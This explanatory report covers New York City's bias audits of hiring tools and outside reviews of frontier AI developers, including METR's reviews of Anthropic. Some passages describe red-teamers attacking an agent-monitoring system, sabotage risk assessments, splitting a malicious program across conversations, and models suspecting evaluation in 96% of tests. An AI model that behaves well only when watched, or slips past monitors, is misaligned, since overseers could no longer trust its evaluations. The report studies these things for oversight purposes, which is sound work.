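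Very small groups can also stay in the audit and distort other groups' ratios. One example from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has 168 applicants, of whom four (2.4%) are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Three of the four scored above the median, so their group ties with Hispanic men for the highest scoring rate, 75%. If the fourth had also scored above the median, the ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1.00 to about 0.75, even though their own scores had not changed.

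This happens because the comparison group is whichever group has the highest rate. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that analysts traditionally choose the groups to compare before they look at the data. With 14 combined categories, some of them tiny, one will usually have the highest rate partly by luck, and an even-handed tool will then appear to disadvantage the others. Not all auditors have followed the city's definition. Gerchick and colleagues found that 54% of audits contained at least one ratio above 1, which is impossible if the comparison group has the highest rate.

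Missing data can matter more than sampling error. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants, and several audits had more applicants with missing data than without. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much each ratio could change if everyone with missing data belonged to the same group. Suppose another 100 people of unknown sex apply to the employer in the example. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 160 out of 600 and the ratio would be 0.67. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.08.

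On that assumption, 70% of the published ratios with enough information for the calculation could actually have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

According to Groves and colleagues, auditors often filled gaps in the data by inferring race and sex from names, although the rules prohibit it. One client with no data on sex assumed that its applicants were half men and half women, like the national population. That split might be about right for all applicants, but it can't show which of the selected applicants were women, and the ratio depends on that.

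### Whose applicants the auditor counts

Audits normally use historical data, which are records of real candidates the tool assessed. Several employers may pool their records. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it gave its own data to the auditor or has never used the tool. The city sets no minimum amount of data that an employer must contribute.

A pooled ratio can differ greatly from one employer's own. Suppose the pool contains 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and the tool selected 2,000 of the men and 1,900 of the women. The ratio is 0.95. One employer contributed 200 men and 200 women, and the tool selected 40 of the men and 20 of the women. That employer's own ratio is 0.50, but it is allowed to post the pooled 0.95. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted an audit. They also found that different employers, including JetBlue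 and Pfizer, had posted audits of HireVue's tools with matching results. The documents did not explain the matches, which could have come from lawful pooling.

An employer may use test data, which can be artificial, if there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, a phrase the rule doesn't define. About 16% of the audit reports used test data. In some, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and in others every group had exactly the same selection rate. Random scores produce ratios close to 1.00 in any large sample, however the real tool behaves.

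Auditors also have considerable freedom with real data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that an audit may exclude certain periods if it discloses the choice, and that auditors largely decide what access and evidence they need. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that somebody acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Getting any data was often the harder problem, because vendors worried about trade secrets and the auditor's client was usually an employer with limited power to make the vendor cooperate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose firm sells software for these audits, also list data requirements and reliability among the law's difficulties in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*.

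### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio contains no information about whether the tool can identify good employees. With enough applicants, a lottery would get an excellent audit.

The impact ratio also doesn't compare errors, so the tool in the earlier example that favoured capable men over capable women would have a ratio of 1.00. A low ratio can also wrongly suggest bias. If a job requires a nursing licence that 40% of the men and 32% of the women who apply hold, a tool that selects exactly the licence holders will have a ratio of 0.80. To tell these cases apart, an auditor would need to know which applicants were qualified, and the city doesn't require that.

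The audits do not cover age or disability. The first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned software that automatically screened out older applicants, according to Wright and colleagues. Such software could have perfect ratios for sex and race. If someone had simply typed in an age limit, the law might not cover the software at all.

Auditing scoring tools at the median does not show the effect of the cut-off an individual employer uses. Suppose that 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. The employer has time for only 100 interviews, and the top 100 scores belong to 70 men and 30 women. At that cut-off the selection rates are 14% and 6%, and the ratio is 0.43. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting disparities across the whole range of scores, which would reveal the disparity with little extra work, since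 the auditor already has the scores.

### Advertising an audit

Sellers were using outside audits to promote hiring tools before the law existed. HireVue, which sells video interviews and online assessments, hired the consultancy ORCAA to do an audit and announced the findings in January 2021. Pymetrics, which assessed applicants with short computer games, worked with researchers at Northeastern University on an audit, which Wilson and colleagues published as *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021).

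ORCAA's audit of HireVue covered one use of its products, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, and relied mainly on documents and interviews. The Northeastern team had access to Pymetrics' source code, which gave it stronger evidence on a narrow question: whether the company carried out the fairness test it claimed to use, which was based on the four-fifths rule. The researchers did not examine whether success in Pymetrics' games predicts success at work, and a model that passes a company's test before release can still produce a low ratio among a particular employer's applicants.

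In its announcement, HireVue said the audit confirmed that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. A customer could easily take this to cover products ORCAA had not reviewed. The Pymetrics audit was published as an academic paper that described its methods and limits, but Pymetrics had paid for the work and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

Local Law 144 has not ended overstated claims. Gerchick and colleagues report that one vendor wrote that its bias audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The published version of the audit gave neither the number of applicants in each group nor the number with missing data. One auditor stated that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The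 city has no pass mark, so a buyer who reads that a tool has passed should ask who set the standard.

### How many employers have published

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants among 391 employers. Most of the employers came from a list of firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so the result may not hold for shops or warehouses. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send by email.

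The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may use no automated tool, may consider its tool exempt, may be waiting for an auditor, or may have withheld a bad result, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York City.

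Employers published very good results, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers with bad results did not publish them. They report that auditors interviewed for the companion study thought many tools on the market fell below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These accounts somewhat support this suspicion, but auditors see only the clients who come to them.

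In a later collection, Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the 116 audits available by November 2024 included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is more compatible with the earlier finding than it seems, because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios and is counted if just one is low. All the low ratios concerned race, or race and sex combined. The researchers found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, but some employers may have stopped using the tool.

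### The Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. According to DLA Piper, the audit called the enforcement system "ineffective". The city relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff called its 311 helpline to ask about hiring tools. 75% of their calls never reached the department responsible, and on one call, the caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation (Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

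The department had found one problem in its review of the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, including doubts about auditors' independence and methods. Timko and Schmidt explain that the companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The department was checking the employers most likely to comply, so it could not have discovered one that had never posted anything.

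The city replied that it had limited resources and no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It was unlikely to find such evidence, because most complaints were misdirected and its sample was made up of publishers. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to monitor the yearly deadline, take technical advice more often and ask for demonstrations of tools. It refused to investigate why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees on the main findings with *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

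The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given it more money and staff. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive investigations, with algorithmic decisions among the priorities, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. WilmerHale defends businesses in such investigations, so it has some reason to emphasise the danger. To prove that an employer needed an audit, the new staff will still have to establish how much weight the employer gives to a score.

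Other states have not copied the city's bias audit requirement. Cunningham and Witt report that since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use AI. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires detailed notices but no bias audit. Courts there may consider an employer's own bias testing as evidence in a discrimination case, which gives employers a reason to test even though they don't have to publish the results.

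### Whether published figures lead to action

The best defence of Local Law 144 is that it makes figures public for regulators and lawyers to use, and was never meant to certify anything. Without publication, the EEOC would normally see such figures only after somebody complained. If an employer posts an impact ratio of 0.60 for Black applicants, a lawyer has a reason to investigate before any applicant suspects a problem.

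One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the reports could support lawsuits or regulatory action, but another thought that an injured applicant would face an impossible burden of proof. None of the three academic studies describes a case that relied on a published audit. An employer facing such a case could easily argue that the figures came mostly from other companies' applicants, or that a comparison at the median is weak evidence about its own cut-off.

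Another problem with the defence is that the employers with the worst figures have the most to lose by publishing them. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and point out that a discrimination case can cost much more. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client with a ratio of 0.60 to risk the fine. If lawmakers protected employers from having their own audits used against them, employers would probably publish more results, but those results would be much less useful to litigants.

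Publishing the audits has still had some effect. The Comptroller's staff could show that the city had missed problems because the audits were public and researchers had collected them. The same access let Gerchick and colleagues discover that some scores were random numbers, which no outsider could have done with a confidential certificate. At least one employer stopped using these tools in the city, though a biased recruiter may have assessed its applicants instead.

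Gerchick and colleagues recommend requiring employers to file every audit in a public register. The register would be more useful if it also listed the tools that employers consider exempt and how much weight each employer gives to those tools' scores. The city could then distinguish an employer that uses no tool from one that paid for an audit and hid it.

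## Outside reviews of frontier AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are harder to assess than the hiring tools that New York City's auditors examine one at a time. Much of the risk comes from unreleased models, the safeguards around released ones, and decisions the developers' staff make in private. Outside reviewers have therefore begun to examine the developer as well as the model. They depend on the developer for access, and the developer usually has some control over what they publish.

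In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a way to grade these reviews. They want reviewers to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as an AI agent deleting important files; theft of models or data; and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Discrimination is not a separate category, so the scheme might do little for a rejected job applicant even if every developer adopted it.

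Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard. These authors have an interest in more auditing, though the paper states openly how little the cheapest kind can establish.

### Why a test of the model is not enough

A reviewer can learn a good deal about a model by sending it thousands of difficult requests, but not whether the developer would notice if the model misbehaved inside the company. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, describes an exercise better suited to that question. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks in 2026 attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Testing the agents alone would have missed these weaknesses,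 because a well-behaved agent does nothing that a faulty monitor would wrongly let through.

Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" to mean drawing a wrong conclusion about the whole from a correct finding about a part. They describe four ways it can happen at a frontier developer.

**Portfolio blindness** comes from examining only a developer's most visible system. A developer may run a carefully restricted public chatbot alongside an internal research model with permission to edit the company's code. A favourable report on the chatbot would be accurate, but a reader who took it to cover the whole company would miss the riskier internal model.

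**Configuration drift** occurs when the system around a model changes but the model itself does not. Suppose a reviewer sends 1,000 requests for help with a cyberattack, and a safety filter stops 990 of them. A week later, the developer loosens the filter because it was refusing legitimate security researchers. The filter then stops 950 of the same requests, so the number that get through rises from 10 to 50.

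The third error is to assume that safe components make a safe product. A model might refuse to write a complete malicious program but write five harmless-looking parts of it in separate conversations. An agent that divides up tasks and joins the results could then produce the complete program. Conversely, strong outside controls can keep a worrying model fairly safe.

The last, **boundary mismatch**, concerns security. A developer may protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and abuse monitoring but leave the computers that store its models poorly defended. A thief who copied a model from those computers could run it without any of those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

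### How quickly a finding expires

A correct finding can become misleading within days, as the filter example shows. Developers also change the instructions a model receives, the tools it can use, and the rules that send some users' questions to a different model.

Brundage and colleagues suggest checking more often the things that change faster. Reviewers could examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, look again whenever the developer releases a model or has a serious incident, and use automatic monitoring for filters and settings. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on and would lapse when one of them changed.

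Somebody would still have to decide which changes matter. A developer may change its service many times a week, and cancelling the certificate each time would soon leave every product uncertified. Accountants use the established concept of materiality for such decisions, though it fits AI awkwardly. According to the paper, there is no consensus yet on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new review.

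### The four AI Assurance Levels

The proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) range from a short examination of one system to permanent inspection of a company that might be lying. Each level includes the access provided by the previous one.

| Level | Time | Access | Main methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system through an API, the connection customers' software uses; some internal documents; written statements from the company | Tests for dangerous abilities, limited attacks on the system, interviews with key staff | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
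| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the model's internal workings; safety documents, incident records and samples of training logs; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests, looking for hidden abilities, checking that the tested model is the one in service | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and to training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring, and review of major decisions as the company makes them | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
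| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers; inspection of sites at short notice | Several independent teams, checks on the hardware, unannounced visits, rewards for whistle-blowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million dollars a year. The dates they give for the two higher levels depend on heavy investment beginning soon. They consider AAL-3 at least very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible, so a developer that claimed either in 2026 would need to explain how it had reached that level.

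AAL-4 borrows from arms-control verification, where each side assumes that the other may cheat. Sellers of hiring tools are unlikely to need this level of assurance, but the paper that proposes it suggests that governments might one day need it to check an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

AAL-1 and the accountants' lower level of assurance are both called "limited assurance", but nobody yet enforces the AAL definitions. Conclusions under the two can still sound much alike. In the paper's example for AAL-1, the auditor tested a system through an API for three weeks and "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks".

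### What a limited review can catch

An AAL-1 review can find dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents, and safeguards that fail in simple ways. It is likely to miss abilities that only a skilled tester could draw out, and differences between what the documents describe and what staff do. It also can't be expected to find an undisclosed model or deliberate concealment, because the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust.

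Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had argued that the risk of two models carrying out sabotage was very low but not negligible. METR examined drafts of that argument and other material from the company. It acknowledged that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to manipulate the review. Three of Brundage and colleagues list METR as their employer, so their choice of example is not entirely disinterested.

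A later review shows more clearly what this sort of work can catch. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its weaker models, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. It also criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and said that one of the report's arguments overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

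METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but its own tests and the absence of public reports of the model automating a field had since given it better reasons to agree. A press release could truthfully state that METR agreed, but a reader would need the full review to learn that the evidence Anthropic had offered was inadequate.

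The developer's terms can also limit a review. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It did neither, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions. But readers know this only from the review itself, and they might never have learned that it existed if Anthropic had vetoed publication.

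### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more access to Anthropic for its next project, which estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters because AI that helps build better AI could shorten the time available to find and correct safety problems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project from 12 August to 29 October 2026, which is roughly half a year's work for one person.

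METR's reviewers interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined records of benchmark scores, training, computing power, staffing and the company's own use of AI. Some of the scores came from models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself.

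METR's review is hard to place on the AAL scale. Its length and its use of interviews and internal records resemble AAL-2, but an AAL-2 auditor would also have repeated some of Anthropic's tests on the models. Even AAL-1 includes direct use of a system. METR could question the company's figures closely, but it had to trust the company's measurements of unreleased models.

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

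Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The assessment gave several estimates of how fast that number was rising compared with the earlier period:

| Calculation | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
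| Range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because, according to Brinsa, it covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also changes with assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, and METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. If the estimate were 1.1, there would be very little acceleration to explain.

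Bot Mutiny describes at least two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's scores understate its models by comparison. These explanations lead to quite different views of the company, and the index alone can't show which is right.

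METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the current acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Staff also gave other explanations, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

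Informal staff polls gave a much higher number, with employees thinking on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the computers to run it, and faster work on bad ideas doesn't improve the model.

These findings apply to tasks with clear instructions and answers that can be marked. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it is unclear how well they carry over to more complicated real work. News reports tended to omit this qualification. According to the summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The summary doesn't mention well-specified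 tasks or give a range.

### The dispute over a factor of two

On the same day, METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about the company's August report. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Developers use such thresholds to decide when to take further precautions, so a late warning could matter even if the immediate risk was small.

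The public version of the August report stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw a private version, which was less definite. By Brinsa's account, its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also said it was plausible that the company's overall speedup exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

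The public wording was arguably accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But when a figure is this uncertain and this close to a threshold, knowing which side the central estimate falls on is not very informative. Readers needed to know how close the figure was to 2. The private version gave METR that information, but the public version left it out.

Some METR staff went further than the review. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thought from reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors to themselves.) Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall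 rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The company reached a similar practical position within a week of the review, though it still disagreed about the reason. The timing suggests that an outsider with access to the private figures can challenge a company's wording on a point that testing the public product could not have revealed, but it doesn't prove that METR's work caused the change.

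### What readers can check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR reports that Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

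Readers can examine the calculation based on the benchmark index, object to its assumptions and argue for a lower estimate, but they can't rerun the benchmarks on the unreleased models, which matter a great deal to the result. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump in ability and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Adding the internal models makes a lasting acceleration more plausible.

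Readers can check even less of what METR says about the future. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck to the acceleration continuing over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A legislator deciding whether to act before 2028 would probably care more about that analysis than about the past year's growth rate. METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

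Redactions don't always have this effect. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, on the risks from AI agents inside their companies. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers can rely much more on a report with that statement than on one whose best evidence is missing.

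Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He accepted that the redactions made METR's assessment harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details that could help rivals go faster.

Accountants also rely on evidence the public never sees, so secrecy alone doesn't make a review worthless. But someone else can usually inspect an accountant's files, as the American regulator did at BF Borgers, while no comparable body examines METR's notes. Brundage and colleagues want legislators to create one, modelled on the American board that oversees company auditors, and would let some regulators see unredacted reports. Mowshowitz supports a quicker remedy, in which Congress would subpoena the full assessment and what the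 company knows about the subject.

### Models that suspect a test

Reviewers with access to a model can also learn less about it than they seem to. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases. Good behaviour in such tests is therefore weaker evidence of how the model would behave when it didn't suspect it was being evaluated.

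If a reviewer runs 3,000 prompts that resemble real use and finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. But if the model identified 96% of the prompts as possible tests, only the other 120 show how it behaves when it does not. For those 120, the upper bound is about 2.5%. Even that bound assumes the 120 prompts are typical of the rest, which is doubtful because they may have been too easy or too dull to look like tests.

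This doesn't mean that the model was hiding anything. A person who suspects that a caller is a mystery shopper may behave exactly as usual. But the ordinary test can't distinguish a model that is always careful from one that is careful only when it thinks somebody is watching. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its August analysis, the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

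Reviewers can try to get around this problem by studying records of real use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test, and by looking for signs of suspicion in its internal workings. Both methods require more than outside access to the system. An AAL-1 reviewer with only an API and the model's written reasoning could notice a suspicion that the model wrote down but would probably miss an unwritten one. This is a strong argument for AAL-2 as models improve, because AAL-1 reviews, the cheapest kind, lose much of their value with the models that most need review.

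### Illinois and the White House accord

Most of these reviews have been voluntary. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

An annual audit would at least stop a developer from commissioning a review only when it expected a good result. How much more it achieves will depend on the criteria. Large platforms in the EU have a yearly audit, and Meta's auditor accepted the company's own definition of how quickly it had to answer complaints. An auditor could likewise accept a developer's own definition of "appropriate testing" if its safety policy promised only that before release. A promise to delay any model that completed more than two of 20 specified cyberattacks would be much easier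 to check and much harder to meet with paperwork alone.

Annual reports could also come too late. If an auditor finished in March and the developer released a new model in April, the public might wait nearly a year for the next report. Brundage and colleagues propose adding a review after each major release. According to their comparison, the California and New York laws on frontier AI also don't cover emotional dependence and similar harms that worry ordinary users, though companies' own policies partly do.

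The federal government has asked for outside assessment without passing a law that requires it. On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord with some of the largest AI companies. Desai explains that developers are expected under the accord to monitor risks, put controls in place inside the company and have outsiders check that these are effective. An independent board committee would oversee the findings and the company's response.

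The accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to deal with conflicts of interest. Even New York City excludes auditors who helped to develop the tool they audit. Under the accord, one developer could hire the consultants who designed its controls to read documents for three days, while another could give an unconnected team three months with its models, staff and incident records. Both could claim to have kept the commitment, and a customer comparing their press releases might not notice the difference.

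Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and outside checks on the quality of the work. An accord can be a sensible start when methods are still changing, and companies can sign one much faster than a legislature can pass a law. It would have been easy to require each developer to publish the assessor's name, its financial ties to the company and how long the work took.

### Who pays the assessor

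METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. Its money comes from other sources, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The lack of a fee removes the most obvious conflict of interest, since Anthropic can't threaten to withhold payment.

A developer that pays METR no fee can still withhold access. METR's work depends on that access, and an assessor that hopes to return has a reason to be tactful. Access also comes with terms, so Groves and colleagues, who count an assessor as a third party only if it has no contract with the company, might class METR as a second party even without a fee. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that it has kept its independence, but outsiders cannot know what it might have written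 if it did not need access again.

Brundage and colleagues argue that an assessor's payment must not depend on the result, but that this rule is not enough, because the assessor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees can count as a threat to its independence. There are so few frontier developers that assessors would find it hard to stay under such a limit. A firm with four such clients, each paying $1 million a year, would need nearly $2.7 million of other income to bring each client's share down to 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for frontier AI may have to be higher.

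Another conflict of interest arises because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them and hold shares in those companies. They may be unable to sell the shares quickly if the company is private. Under the paper's proposal, lead auditors could not own shares in a company they audit, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose theirs. A recent employee could help with a narrow technical question under somebody else's direction. This seems a fair compromise, because excluding everyone with a connection might leave an independent team that lacked the expertise to understand the training logs.

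At AAL-3, the paper would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. Who chooses the assessor matters as much as who pays, since neutral funding would help less if the developer could still pick a friendly firm. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the company's board, could do some of the choosing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust could ask for an outside review of the August report but had not done so. An assessor appointed by the trust would have somewhat less reason to please the managers it was assessing.

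### What useful assessment requires

The Center for Democracy & Technology accepts that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. But its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. It gives the example of New York City's law on hiring tools, whose scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

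These warnings can be restated as conditions for an assessment to meet. METR's work at Anthropic does fairly well on the first, because it studied a process that could affect every later model. METR did not try to meet the second, since a study of research speed has little to offer people harmed by a chatbot or rejected by an algorithm. Whether the work meets the third depends on how people use the result. The assessment will have protected the public if a regulator uses it to demand the main evidence, but it will have protected the company if a developer cites METR's visit as proof of openness while that evidence stays secret.

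Policymakers disagree about who should assess developers. Some proposals would license private verification organisations, others would create a single testing body or have a government agency approve models before release, and some would place outside assessors inside the companies. These arrangements differ in the access they give assessors. An assessor who works inside the company every day will see more than one who visits for three weeks, but will also find it harder to stay independent.

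### The case for secrecy and flexible methods

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help rivals do the same, and if faster progress is the danger, publication might increase the risk that the assessment was meant to measure. Assessors can also be a security weakness. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but a developer could reasonably hesitate to share its most valuable secrets with an assessor.

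These reasons are stronger grounds for withholding information from the public than from the assessor. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways to grant access with little risk of a leak, such as having assessors work at the company's offices on monitored computers, or dividing the evidence so that nobody on the team sees all of it. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets each side protect its secrets during a test, though only on small systems. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the assessor draw an unfavourable conclusion, so that the company no longer benefits from refusing.

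A developer can also use redactions to hide damaging information, and an outside reader can't tell whether that motive outweighed the need to protect real secrets. This would be less of a problem if someone other than the developer decided what to redact. A regulator could read the full report, approve redactions that protected real secrets and reject those that only avoided embarrassment. Under the terms of METR's assessment, Anthropic decided what to redact from evidence about its own conduct.

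The case for flexible methods is stronger. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that tests that measure what assessors intend are notoriously difficult to build, and that there is little agreement about the main risks or how they might arise. A law that fixed a list of benchmarks could be out of date before the first audit, and developers could train models to do well on those benchmarks.

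The effect of flexible testing rules depends on whether the developer or the assessor chooses the tests. A developer that chooses can pick tests it expects to pass. It can't prepare as easily when the assessor chooses, and the assessor can also follow up on unexpected results. A law could leave the methods to assessors and still require them to disclose which systems they examined, what access the company refused, which tests they ran, and when. Readers comparing two such reports could at least see which developer had allowed more access.
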